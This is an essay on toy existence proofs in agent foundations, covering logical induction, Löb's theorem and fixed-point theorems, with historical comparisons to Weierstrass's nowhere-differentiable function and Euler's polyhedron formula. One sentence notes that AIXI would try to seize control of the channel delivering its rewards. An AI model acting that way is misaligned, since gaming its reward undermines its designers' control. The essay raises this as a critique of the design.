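# Toy existence proofs in agent foundations: do odd constructions lead to principled theories?

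## What a toy existence proof is and what it is supposed to lead to

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and agents. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Much of the field developed in the 2010s around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers wanted to know how machines more capable than people should reason before anyone built one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the field's main problems: what makes a decision good, how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet worked out, how an agent can trust a successor cleverer than itself, and what kind of reasoning would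 leave an agent willing to accept correction from its makers.

Textbook theories of rational choice do not answer these questions, because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she reasons about. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can modify her own mind. Alexei's case has a satisfactory theory in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant feel that it lets them understand how Alexei works,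 and they want the same understanding of Emmy.

Experiments play almost no part in agent foundations. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the subject as the attempt to understand something that has not happened yet, and finds it hard to see how an experiment would bear on it. Some of his readers disputed this view at length. Researchers instead define, prove and build. They often begin with a toy existence proof, a contrived construction, usually useless in practice, that shows several desirable properties can hold together. They hope that a principled theory will follow.

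### The hoped-for route

Critch, in *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*, asks for the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. Logic already settles the answer, but a reasoner who has not yet worked it out faces what is called logical uncertainty. Someone with a minute to think should say 10 per cent, someone with a day might come down to 1 per cent, and someone with unlimited calculation would say 0. Starting at 50 per cent would be worse than starting at 10, and Critch wants "a principled theory from which this claim would follow". Ordinary probability theory does not supply one, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

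A researcher who hopes to reach such a theory by way of a toy existence proof goes through four steps.

1. List the properties that an ideal reasoner should have. Each of them is a desideratum (plural desiderata). One might be that an unknown decimal digit starts at 10 per cent; another, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.
2. Find a construction, meaning a fully specified object such as an algorithm, that has all the properties at once. Speed and elegance do not matter.
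3. Find the criterion behind it: a single general condition from which many of the desiderata follow, and which many other constructions may satisfy as well.
4. Derive consequences of the criterion that nobody had put on the list.

A criterion or small set of axioms is a principled theory when it has such consequences and there are independent reasons to accept it.

The discussion under *My take on agent foundations*, a 2018 blog post, compares desiderata to data points and a criterion to a hypothesis that fits them. The post's example is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem in economics. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, for instance) acts as if to maximise the expected value of some quantity, called utility. The comparison shows why a researcher cannot stop at the second step.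 A construction made to meet ten desiderata is like a curve drawn through ten points, and one can always draw such a curve, whether or not there is a law behind the points. New consequences support a criterion in the way that successful predictions support a scientific hypothesis.

The comparison is weaker on the data side. Data in this field are intuitions about what a concept ought to mean, and a commenter objected that people's intuitions differ and that having good ones is part of the skill. Nobody can look up whether a desideratum is correct. A good criterion may also count against some of the desiderata that prompted it. According to the post, the criterion of logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, fits a majority of the listed properties but not all of them.

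### Why researchers wanted constructions at all

The simplest reason is that a list of attractive properties may be inconsistent, and a construction that has all of them shows that it isn't. Soares and Fallenstein ran into this problem with logical priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to logical sentences before doing any work on them. One group had defined a desirable prior, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computation could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that it was unclear which properties of a logical prior were desirable and which were possible.

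Another reason for the method is that it can reveal confusion about the problem. *Unbounded analysis*, an exposition of the method by its practitioners, defines an unbounded solution as one that would work given unlimited computing power. If nobody can write down even an unbounded solution, people do not yet know what work the program is supposed to do, and faster computers alone would not solve the problem.

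The standard example is the method for playing perfect chess in Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). From the current position, the machine considers every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. Every line must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards to find the value of the current position, assuming that each side always picks its best move. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves a side, there are about 10¹²⁰ lines to examine. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

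Shannon did not throw the tree of moves away. He cut it off after a fixed number of moves and scored the positions at the ends with a rough formula (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns), and he kept the backward reasoning as it was. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after several further ideas, such as a method for skipping branches that cannot affect the result. MIRI's writers like to set Shannon beside Edgar Allan Poe. In 1836 Poe argued, correctly, that a supposed chess-playing automaton had a man inside it, but one of his grounds was that no machinery could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the one before. Soares and Fallenstein see in Poe an intelligent man who lacked the idea of a search tree. (Shannon complained of a different mistake, namely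 that Poe thought a machine that always wins no harder to design than one that sometimes does.)

The chess story is good evidence that an impractical solution can give engineers the outline of a practical one, but poor evidence that constructions lead to criteria. The rules of chess and the definition of checkmate were there from the start. Shannon took from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games the fact that every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, which he called "of the nature of an existence theorem". The standard of perfect play therefore came before the procedure, whereas in agent foundations the standard is usually missing.

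The method is also known to go wrong when a toy model leaves out what made the problem hard. For example, someone might ask how an agent could safely approve a more capable successor, and be told that the agent should simulate the successor exactly. This works only if the agent is bigger than its successor, but the successor is supposed to be the more capable one. A toy model can also leave the hard part in an undefined symbol, as when a chess theorist tells the program to pick the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and never explains how to compute it. When an answer seems too easy, *Unbounded analysis* recommends stating exactly what is wrong with it and adding that to the list as a new desideratum. The first two steps of the route may therefore repeat, and the list may grow for years.

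Another advantage of a full specification is that nobody can avoid its consequences by claiming to have meant something else. For example, once Hutter had defined AIXI, others could point out that it would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards.

*My take on agent foundations* gives the most modest account of what a construction is for. Critics had complained that the logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. The post says this misses the point, because the algorithm's primary purpose is to show that the logical induction criterion can be satisfied at all, which sets the criterion above loose collections of desiderata that may not be satisfiable. A well-designed artificial reasoner might one day meet the criterion without resembling the algorithm, so on this view the algorithm can be forgotten once it has been checked. The post also suggests that engineers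 could use such criteria to formally verify real systems. An otherwise sympathetic commenter denied that this was a key motive and compared the work to developing calculus before building a rocket, where the main benefit is knowing what one is doing.

### Possible and right

To show that a set of properties is possible is not to show that it is the right set. A table in Critch's talk keeps the two apart. In slightly simplified form it runs:

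| Field | Ideal | Minimal sufficient conditions | Arguments that it is desirable | Evidence that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice, economics | Utility maximiser | Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Dutch book arguments, compelling axioms | AIXI and others |
| Probability theory | Bayesian updater | Axioms of probability | Dutch book arguments, compelling axioms | Solomonoff induction |
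| Logical uncertainty | Logical inductor | ??? | Dutch book arguments, older desiderata | The 2016 algorithm |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. A Dutch book argument recommends certain rules because anyone who breaks them can be made to lose money this way. A Bayesian updater uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities when evidence arrives. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that considers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones.

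Toy existence proofs belong in the last column. Neither AIXI nor Solomonoff induction is computable, so "feasible" there means little more than that the thing can be defined without contradiction. Nothing in the column gives a reason to want the ideal. The question marks are Critch's. Logical induction had a criterion and an algorithm that met it, but no short list of simple conditions that would suffice for it, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms suffice for utility maximisation.

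The dates in the table don't fit the four-step route well. The axioms of probability date from 1933 and Solomonoff's predictor from 1964, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms date from the 1940s and AIXI from 2000. In both complete rows, then, the axioms came decades before the construction. The construction came first only in the row with the gap. Two rows are a small sample, but they are a reason not to assume that the route runs from construction to axioms.

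Still, a construction can indirectly change opinions about what is desirable. One lesson Critch draws from logical induction is that a reasoner can trust its own judgement without falling into paradox, which many would have doubted. He also lists things that turned out to be less necessary than they seemed. For example, a designer doesn't have to build logical consistency into the reasoner by hand, because a sufficiently good betting procedure learns to imitate it.

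A construction establishes a "there exists" claim, while a criterion supports a "for all" claim, that every reasoner meeting the criterion has a certain property, however it works inside. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, use the same phrases to separate two ambitions for the field. One is a theory good enough to build at least one advanced agent whose behaviour people understand. The other, far more demanding, is a theory that would predict roughly what any agent will do, including agents built by methods nobody understands. A toy existence proof could be a step towards the first but has no direct bearing on the second. Rice and Manheim also describe a weaker case for the research, which they call deconfusion and which does not require a precise theory at the end. By that standard, a construction succeeds even if it only makes someone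 less confused. The standard is hard to apply to historical cases because the makers of almost any construction could claim to have met it.

### Three tests and four outcomes

To test whether a construction led to a theory, we can ask whether a criterion appeared, whether it had consequences that nobody had built in, and whether the construction helped anyone find it. The first two questions are mathematical, and anyone can check the answers against the published theorems. The third is historical and requires evidence of influence beyond the construction having come first, such as a technique or definition that passed from the construction into the theory, or testimony from the people involved.

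A toy existence proof can have four outcomes. The construction has been generalised if it is now one instance of a theory. It has been replaced if a different idea is now used for the problem, though it may still have helped if someone learned from its faults where to look. It is isolated if no later work has built on it, and this verdict is always provisional. The case is incomplete as long as no construction meets all the desiderata.

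### Provability and Löb's theorem

Several constructions in agent foundations depend on what a formal system can prove about itself. A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a machine to check any proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms concern the natural numbers. It proves 2 + 2 = 4, which means only that the statement has a proof from those axioms.

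Kurt Gödel found a way to give every formula and proof a code number, which lets Peano arithmetic express "there is a proof of A" as a claim about numbers. Logicians write this claim as □A. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is a statement of arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic proves it. Peano arithmetic can also express its own consistency, as the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A proof of consistency within Peano arithmetic therefore couldn't reassure anyone who doubted it, because it would show that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

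Löb's theorem answers a related question, which Leon Henkin asked in 1952, about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Martin Löb replied in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. He showed that if Peano arithmetic proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"), then it proves A. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove □A → A for every A, not only for those A that it proves anyway.

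Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the argument with a joke. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus." Assume that whatever is provable is true. If S is provable, then S is true, and together these imply that I am Santa Claus. So if S is provable, I am Santa Claus. That is S itself, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and I am Santa Claus. The mistake is assuming that whatever is provable is true. Löb's proof uses the same argument but makes that assumption only for a single sentence A.

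The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about Peano arithmetic (PA). Here □A means that PA proves A. First, if PA proves A, it also proves □A. Second, PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion. Third, PA proves □A → □□A. Now suppose that PA proves □A → A for a particular sentence A.

1. By a technique of Gödel's there is a sentence B such that Peano arithmetic proves B ↔ (□B → A). B plays the part of S.
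2. From B one can derive □B → A, so from □B one can derive □(□B → A), and from this □□B → □A.
3. But □B also gives □□B. Hence □B → □A.
4. With the assumption □A → A, this yields □B → A.
5. That is the right-hand side of step 1, so Peano arithmetic proves B, and therefore □B. By step 4 it proves A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", and Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* goes in the other direction and derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □A → A. Adding "not A" as an axiom gives a system that proves A has no proof in Peano arithmetic. That is equivalent to the new system being consistent, so the new system proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. Since adding "not A" leads to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic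 proves A.

*Embedded Agency* gives an example of how this can harm an agent. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It first searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let A be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If A were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. Both halves of A would then be true, the second because an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true in logic. This reasoning can be carried out in the program's own formal system, so the system proves that if A is provable, then A is true (□A → A). By Löb's theorem, the system then proves A, and the program, given enough time to search, takes the $5. The flaw in the design is hard to see until someone writes it out in full, which is another reason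 to do so.

### Fixed-point theorems

The other tool guarantees that certain circular requirements can be met. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of a traffic jam, and drivers who hear the forecast change their plans, so that the real chance of a jam becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. The forecast is accurate if p = 0.5, because the real chance is then also 0.5. A point that a map sends to itself, as 0.5 is here, is called a fixed point. For forecasts between 0 and 1, there is always at least one fixed point if the real chance varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps. The graph of the real chance starts on or above the diagonal of a square, where forecast and real chance are equal, and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions. It says that every continuous map from a closed, bounded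 and convex region, such as a disc or a ball, into itself has a fixed point, so it also covers a thousand forecasts that all influence one another.

If the response jumps, the guarantee fails. For example, if a jam is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible when it is one half or more, no forecast is accurate. Kakutani's theorem handles such cases by letting the map send a point to a set of points. If drivers are indifferent when the forecast is exactly one half, any chance of a jam from 0 to 1 could result. The forecast of one half is then in the set it maps to, which makes it a fixed point. The theorem requires, roughly, that the sets have no holes and fill the gaps at the jumps.

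Game theorists use Kakutani's theorem to show that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. According to *Fixed Point Discussion*, MIRI's researchers used the theorem for reflective oracles, which let agents reason about other agents like themselves. Critch reports that, with Brouwer's theorem, an algorithm can protect itself against a fairly arbitrary set of betting strategies. Both theorems establish that a fixed point exists but give no reason to prefer one fixed point to another. For example, if drivers always did exactly what a traffic forecast predicted, every forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster would need a reason other than accuracy to choose one.

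## Weierstrass's function: a monster that turned out to be typical

Brouwer's theorem requires only that a map be continuous. A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output, so that its graph has no jumps. It has a derivative at a point if its graph has a definite slope there, meaning that the lines from that point to nearby points on the graph approach a single slope as the nearby points get closer. The graph of |x| is continuous but has a corner at 0, where the slope is −1 on one side and 1 on the other. For much of the nineteenth century, mathematicians assumed that a continuous function could have only isolated corners. André-Marie Ampère published a supposed proof in 1806. According to Nautilus' *Math's Beautiful Monsters*, he relied on the "intuitively evident" fact that a continuous curve has stretches where it rises, falls or stays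 level, and by the middle of the century almost every calculus textbook quoted him.

In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. Mathematicians came to call such functions monsters, a word for objects that seem pathological because they break an accepted expectation.

### A sum of ever steeper waves

Weierstrass's function is an infinite sum of cosine waves:

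W(x) = cos(πx) + a cos(bπx) + a² cos(b²πx) + a³ cos(b³πx) + …

Weierstrass required a to lie between 0 and 1, b to be an odd whole number, and ab to be greater than 1 + 3π/2, which is about 5.71. If a = 1/2, the smallest b that works is 13, which gives ab = 6.5. Each wave is then half as high as the one before and oscillates 13 times as fast.

The sum is continuous because the heights shrink so quickly. The first 20 waves approximate W to within two millionths at every x, and adding more waves makes the error arbitrarily small. Each of these finite sums is continuous, and a function that continuous functions approximate uniformly across all x must be continuous too.

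The steepest slope, by contrast, grows by a factor of 6.5 with each wave, from π to 6.5π to 6.5²π and so on. This doesn't prove that W has no slope, because steep waves might cancel one another. Weierstrass's proof rules out such cancellation. The proof starts with any point x and any whole number m.

1. Mark the points k/13ᵐ on the line, where k runs through the whole numbers. Take the marked point nearest to x, and let y and z be the marked points on either side of that one. Then x lies between y and z, no more than 1.5/13ᵐ from either.
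2. Consider the line from x to y on the graph. The first m waves contribute at most π(1 + 6.5 + … + 6.5ᵐ⁻¹) to its slope, which is less than 0.572 × 6.5ᵐ.
3. Because 13 is odd, all the remaining waves are at a crest at both y and z, or all are at a trough. Suppose they are at a crest. On the way from x to y none of them can fall overall, so they cannot cancel one another. The largest of them rises by at least 1/2ᵐ, because x is close to a point where that wave is at a trough. A rise of 1/2ᵐ over a distance of at most 1.5/13ᵐ contributes at least 0.666 × 6.5ᵐ to the steepness.
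4. The remaining waves therefore outweigh the first m, and the line from x to y has a steepness of at least 0.094 × 6.5ᵐ. The same holds for the line from x to z, but it slopes the opposite way, since y and z are both higher than x on the graph (or both lower, if the waves are at a trough).

For m = 10 the steepness exceeds 12 million. As m grows, y and z approach x while the two lines become steeper without limit, in opposite directions. Their slopes have no common limit, so W has no derivative at x. Since x can be any point, W has no derivative anywhere. The odd-looking condition on ab is exactly what makes the contribution in step 3 larger than the one in step 2.

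### Earlier examples

Several people found such functions before Weierstrass, but none had published one with a complete proof. Bernard Bolzano in Prague built a continuous function out of ever finer zigzags. The survey *Differentiability versus continuity* (2018) dates it to 1822, while Andrew Aberdein, in *Mathematical Monsters* (2019), places the first examples in the 1830s. Bolzano showed that every interval contains points where the function has no derivative, which is weaker than showing that it has no derivative anywhere. His manuscript was not published until the twentieth century.

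Charles Cellérier in Geneva described his own example of a continuous function with no derivative at any point as "very important and I think new" and put it in a folder that became public only after his death. Bernhard Riemann told his students about the sum of sin(n²x)/n² over all positive whole numbers n. He did not publish a proof that this function has no derivative at any point, and Joseph Gerver showed in 1970 that it does have one at some points.

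### What Hermite and Poincaré objected to

The best-known reaction is Charles Hermite's. In a letter to Thomas Stieltjes of 20 May 1893 (page 318 of the second volume of their correspondence), he turned away "with fright and horror from this lamentable plague" of continuous functions without derivatives. The historian Catherine Goldstein gives the context in *Un arithméticien contre l'arithmétisation*. Hermite had been working with some elegant series and found that the series for their higher derivatives made no sense. He complained that analysis takes away with one hand what it gives with the other, and after the remark about the plague he congratulated Stieltjes on a continued fraction. Goldstein takes "I turn away" to mean only that he was changing the subject. His letters are full of jokes, and in 1880 he had called some of Weierstrass's discontinuous series a marvellous thing.

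Hermite did have a serious objection to parts of the new mathematics. In 1884 he wondered whether certain definitions based on Georg Cantor's work were artificial instead of arising from "the nature of things". He also thought that mistakes could be useful, and in 1881 he asked whether people had not been fortunate to believe, wrongly, that every continuous function has a derivative.

Henri Poincaré objected in his 1899 essay *La logique et l'intuition dans la science mathématique et dans l'enseignement*. He wrote that a crowd of bizarre functions had appeared which seemed to resemble as little as possible the "honest" functions that serve some purpose. He complained that mathematicians, who had once invented functions for practical ends, now invented them to expose their fathers' faulty reasoning, and that nobody would ever get anything else out of them. Poincaré was writing about teaching,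 and he wanted first-year students at the École Polytechnique to be told only that functions without derivatives may exist. But he conceded that, logically, the strange functions were the most general ones and the honest functions were only a tiny part of the whole.

Aberdein quotes the line "Logic sometimes makes monsters" from *The Foundations of Science*, the English translation of 1913, where it introduces a version of the same passage. The line is not in the 1899 essay. Neither is the phrase "an outrage against common sense", which Nautilus also attributes to Poincaré as a description of Weierstrass's work.

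### From one function to most functions

Poincaré's concession was correct, but his prediction was wrong. If ab is less than 1, the slopes of the waves shrink along with their heights, and the lecture notes *weierstrass function* show that the sum then has a derivative everywhere. Weierstrass's proof does not cover values of ab between 1 and 5.71. G. H. Hardy made the first advance by closing this gap in *Weierstrass's non-differentiable function* (1916), where he proved that W has no finite derivative anywhere whenever ab is at least 1. The number b does not have to be odd, or even whole. Weierstrass's bound of 1 + 3π/2, about 5.71, came only from his method of proof.

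The construction does not need cosines. John McCarthy (1953), in *An Everywhere Continuous Nowhere Differentiable Function*, added up straight-sided zigzags whose frequencies grow so fast that the proof takes only a few lines. To find a steep line at a given point, he picks one zigzag and moves a tiny distance that is a whole number of periods for every later one. The later zigzags therefore do not change, the earlier ones barely change, and the chosen one produces most of the steepness. Jon Johnsen has since used basic integration theory to prove that Weierstrass's function is nowhere differentiable, and his method also yields general theorems on functions without derivatives.

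The larger step was to ask how common such functions are. Infinitely many continuous functions have derivatives and infinitely many do not, so counting them does not settle the question. In 1899 René Baire introduced a more suitable way to compare sets of functions. Each continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is treated as a point in a space, and the distance between two functions is the largest vertical gap between their graphs. A ball in this space consists of all the functions within some fixed distance of a given one. A set of functions is nowhere dense if every ball contains a smaller ball that contains no member of the set. A set is meagre, or "of first category", if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets. Baire's theorem is that a meagre set cannot fill the space, or even a single ball. Mathematicians therefore say that most functions, or typical functions, have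 a property if those without it form a meagre set.

In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz each proved that most continuous functions have no derivative at any point. For each whole number k, the proof considers the functions whose graph has at least one point from which no line to another point of the graph is steeper than k. Any function with a derivative somewhere belongs to one of these collections. Each collection is nowhere dense, because one can approximate any continuous function by a graph made of straight segments, then add a sawtooth with very short teeth whose sides are much steeper than k. The result is as close to the original as one likes, but every point on its graph has a line steeper than k to a nearby point. The same is true of every function close enough to it. The functions with a derivative at even one point therefore form a meagre set.

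This proves that monsters exist without giving an example. It does not use Weierstrass's formula, although the low, steep wave it relies on is also the main ingredient of his sum. According to *Differentiability versus continuity*, every continuous function, even a typical one, has a derivative when restricted to some perfect set, meaning a non-empty closed set with no isolated points.

### Brownian paths

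"Most" in Baire's sense differs from "with high probability", and the two can give opposite answers, because the number line can be split into a meagre set and a set of total length zero. For continuous functions they agree, at least for the most important way of choosing one at random, which came from physics.

Brownian motion is the jitter of small particles in a liquid as molecules hit them. Albert Einstein showed in 1905 that a particle's average squared displacement is proportional to the time elapsed. In a time h it therefore moves about √h, in suitable units, so its average speed is about √h/h, or 1/√h. That speed is about 10 over a hundredth of a second and about 1,000 over a millionth. In the idealised model it grows without limit as h shrinks, so the path has no velocity at any moment.

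Einstein needed only the average spread of many particles and did not study the individual paths, although Nautilus presents him as confronting Weierstrass's monster. A few years later, while measuring Brownian motion, the physicist Jean Perrin remarked that the paths reminded him of the mathematicians' continuous functions without derivatives. Norbert Wiener quoted Perrin in the 1923 paper that rigorously defined the probabilities of Brownian paths. In 1933 Wiener, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund proved that, with probability 1, such a path has no derivative at any time. In the 1940s Kiyoshi Itō developed a calculus for quantities that depend on these paths, and banks now use it to price options.

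Perrin's and Wiener's work is good evidence that Weierstrass's function had some influence, since both recognised in nature something that mathematicians had already described. But its influence was limited. Louis Bachelier had modelled share prices by the same kind of random motion in 1900, and Einstein's theory came from the physics of heat. The mathematics of Brownian motion would probably have developed without Weierstrass, though mathematicians would perhaps have been less confident that its paths made sense.

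### Volterra's function and Lebesgue's integral

A second monster had a more direct effect. In calculus, integrating a derivative is supposed to give back the original function, up to a constant. In 1881 Vito Volterra, then a student in Pisa, built a function for which this fails under Riemann's definition of the integral. The function has a derivative everywhere, and that derivative is bounded, but it has no Riemann integral.

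Riemann's integral measures the area under a graph by cutting it into thin vertical strips. In each strip one draws a rectangle up to the highest value of the function and another up to the lowest. The integral exists if the two totals approach each other as the strips get thinner. In a standard version, Volterra's construction goes like this:

1. From the interval between 0 and 1, remove the middle quarter. From each of the two remaining pieces remove a middle part of length 1/16, from each of the four pieces then left a part of length 1/64, and so on. The removed gaps have a total length of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. What is left contains no interval but still has a total length of 1/2.
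2. Let the function be 0 on the leftover set. Inside each gap, at a small distance t from either end, let it be t² sin(1/t), and join the two parts smoothly in the middle.
3. At every leftover point the derivative exists and is 0, because at a distance t the function is never larger than t². Near the ends of a gap, however, the slope is 2t sin(1/t) − cos(1/t), which swings between about −1 and 1 infinitely often.

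Any strip with a leftover point inside it also contains ends of gaps, so the highest and lowest values of the derivative there differ by at least 2. These strips have a total width of at least 1/2, so the two totals differ by at least 1, however thin the strips are.

Henri Lebesgue gave the failure shown by Volterra's example as a reason for his new integral, though he also wanted a better theory of the areas of surfaces. In his first note on the integral, from 1901, he begins by observing that some derivatives have no Riemann integral, and asks for a definition that would include Riemann's and recover functions from their derivatives. Riemann's integral cuts the graph into vertical strips. Lebesgue instead groups together the inputs at which the function has nearly the same value, measures the total length of each group, multiplies it by the value and adds up the results. With this definition,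 integrating any bounded derivative gives back the original function. Volterra's example gave Lebesgue a goal for the integral, but the idea of measuring the length of a complicated set, which his method needed, came chiefly from Émile Borel.

Lebesgue's theory also showed where Ampère went wrong. In 1904 Lebesgue proved that a continuous function that only rises, or only falls, over some stretch has a derivative at almost every point of that stretch (the exceptions have total length zero). Ampère thought every continuous curve had such stretches, which would give it derivatives there, but Weierstrass's function both rises and falls within every interval.

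### What the monster contributed

Weierstrass's function certainly showed that continuity does not imply differentiability, so anyone who needs differentiability has to assume it or prove it. It is less clear how far the function forced mathematicians to sharpen their definitions. According to Nautilus, Weierstrass had already replaced Augustin-Louis Cauchy's verbal definition of the derivative with a precise condition, which he needed to prove that the derivative failed to exist. His function gave others a reason to adopt such definitions.

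The philosopher Hans Hahn was among those who went much further. In 1933 he concluded from such examples that mathematicians should expel intuition from their reasoning and reduce mathematics to logic. Aberdein contrasts him with the logician Solomon Feferman, who argued in 2000 that monsters show only that a formal definition can serve many purposes well and still lack some property that people expected of it. Feferman's reading fits the history better, since intuition about moving particles later led physicists to the same kind of function. Aberdein compares mathematical monsters with those of literature and folklore. He thinks an object is a monster only relative to the classifications of the mathematicians who encounter it. One way to get rid of it is to redefine the terms to exclude it, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos called monster-barring. Fractals, shapes with detail at every scale,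 illustrate this dependence on classification. Weierstrass's graph is a fractal, and fractals have had a settled place in mathematics since Benoît Mandelbrot named them in 1975.

This case counts as generalised by the tests applied to toy existence proofs. Hardy found the exact condition under which sums of this form are nowhere differentiable, Banach and Mazurkiewicz showed that this property is typical of continuous functions, and Brownian paths have it too, though nobody designed them to. In 1899, when Poincaré judged it, the function would have looked isolated.

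The comparison with agent foundations is limited because Weierstrass's function served a different purpose. It showed that a function can be continuous everywhere and differentiable nowhere, but nobody had wanted such a function. Weierstrass had an exact claim to refute, and any counterexample would do. Researchers in agent foundations seldom have so exact a target. His function also became more important when it proved to be typical, whereas an ideal reasoner should be exceptional, so a theorem about most reasoners would not describe it.

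## Euler's polyhedron formula: how counterexamples changed the concepts

Critics of Weierstrass's function disliked it but accepted that it was a function. The exceptions to Euler's polyhedron formula raised a different problem, because nobody had settled what a polyhedron was. Researchers in agent foundations have similarly not settled what an ideal reasoner is.

A polyhedron, on the usual first definition, is a solid whose surface consists of flat polygons. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that every one he tried satisfied

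V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6, and for a square pyramid 5 − 8 + 5. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, began a four-part dialogue about what happened to the formula over the following century and a half. He wanted to show that mathematics grows by criticising and improving guesses, instead of piling up certain theorems.

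### Cauchy's proof

The proof at the centre of the dialogue goes back to an 1811 paper by Cauchy. It treats the polyhedron as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board. Only a face has gone, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The cube's network has 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube needs five diagonals, giving 8 − 17 + 10.
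3. Take away the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Sometimes an edge and a face disappear, and sometimes two edges, a corner and a face. The total stays the same either way. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The third step can fail even for the cube. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes only a face, so the total drops. Removing triangles in a bad order can also split the network in two. The proof therefore needs a safe order, and according to Lakatos, nobody proposed a proof that one always exists until 1941. He calls the cube a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof but satisfies the formula, whereas a global counterexample refutes the formula itself.

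### A hollow cube and a picture frame

Simon Lhuilier published several global counterexamples in 1812–13. He got the idea for one from a friend's mineral collection, in which some opaque crystals sat inside transparent ones. A cube with a cubic hollow inside has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Cauchy's flattening step fails for this solid because cutting a face out of either cube leaves the other cube's surface closed.

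A picture frame made of four bars, with slanting joints at the corners, has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces (four each on the front, on the back, around the outside and around the opening), so V − E + F = 0. Flattening fails here too, because the surface still runs all the way around the opening after one face is removed.

If the front and back of the frame are each a single ring-shaped face, the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame then satisfies the formula, although Cauchy's proof still doesn't apply to it.

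### Five ways to respond

Lakatos has pupils in an imaginary classroom give the responses, often in the words of real mathematicians. Delta, who defends the formula against every challenge, repeats Hermite's and Poincaré's complaints about functions without derivatives but applies them to polyhedra.

One pupil wants to surrender the conjecture and try something else, because a single counterexample refutes it. This is logically sound, but the class would be discarding an argument that works for cubes and pyramids without asking why it works for them.

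Delta prefers monster-barring. He says that a polyhedron is a single connected surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. Ernest de Jonquières argued this way before the French Academy in 1890. To exclude the frame, he required that through every point in space there be some plane that cuts the polyhedron in just one polygon. Planes through the opening of a frame always cut it in two polygons. But the condition also excludes some dented solids that have no opening. Each new exception needs another clause in the definition. The process could end by making the formula true by definition, and so uninformative, if a polyhedron is defined as anything for which V − E + F = 2, as Richard Baltzer more or less suggested in 1860.

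Exception-barring accepts the hollow cube and the frame as polyhedra but restricts the theorem to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. As Lakatos explains in *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, it is hard to know when the list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier's list omitted two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge, for which V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and nobody noticed until Johann Hessel did in 1832. Restricting the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, avoids these exceptions but also excludes many dented polyhedra that obey the formula and for which Cauchy's proof works.

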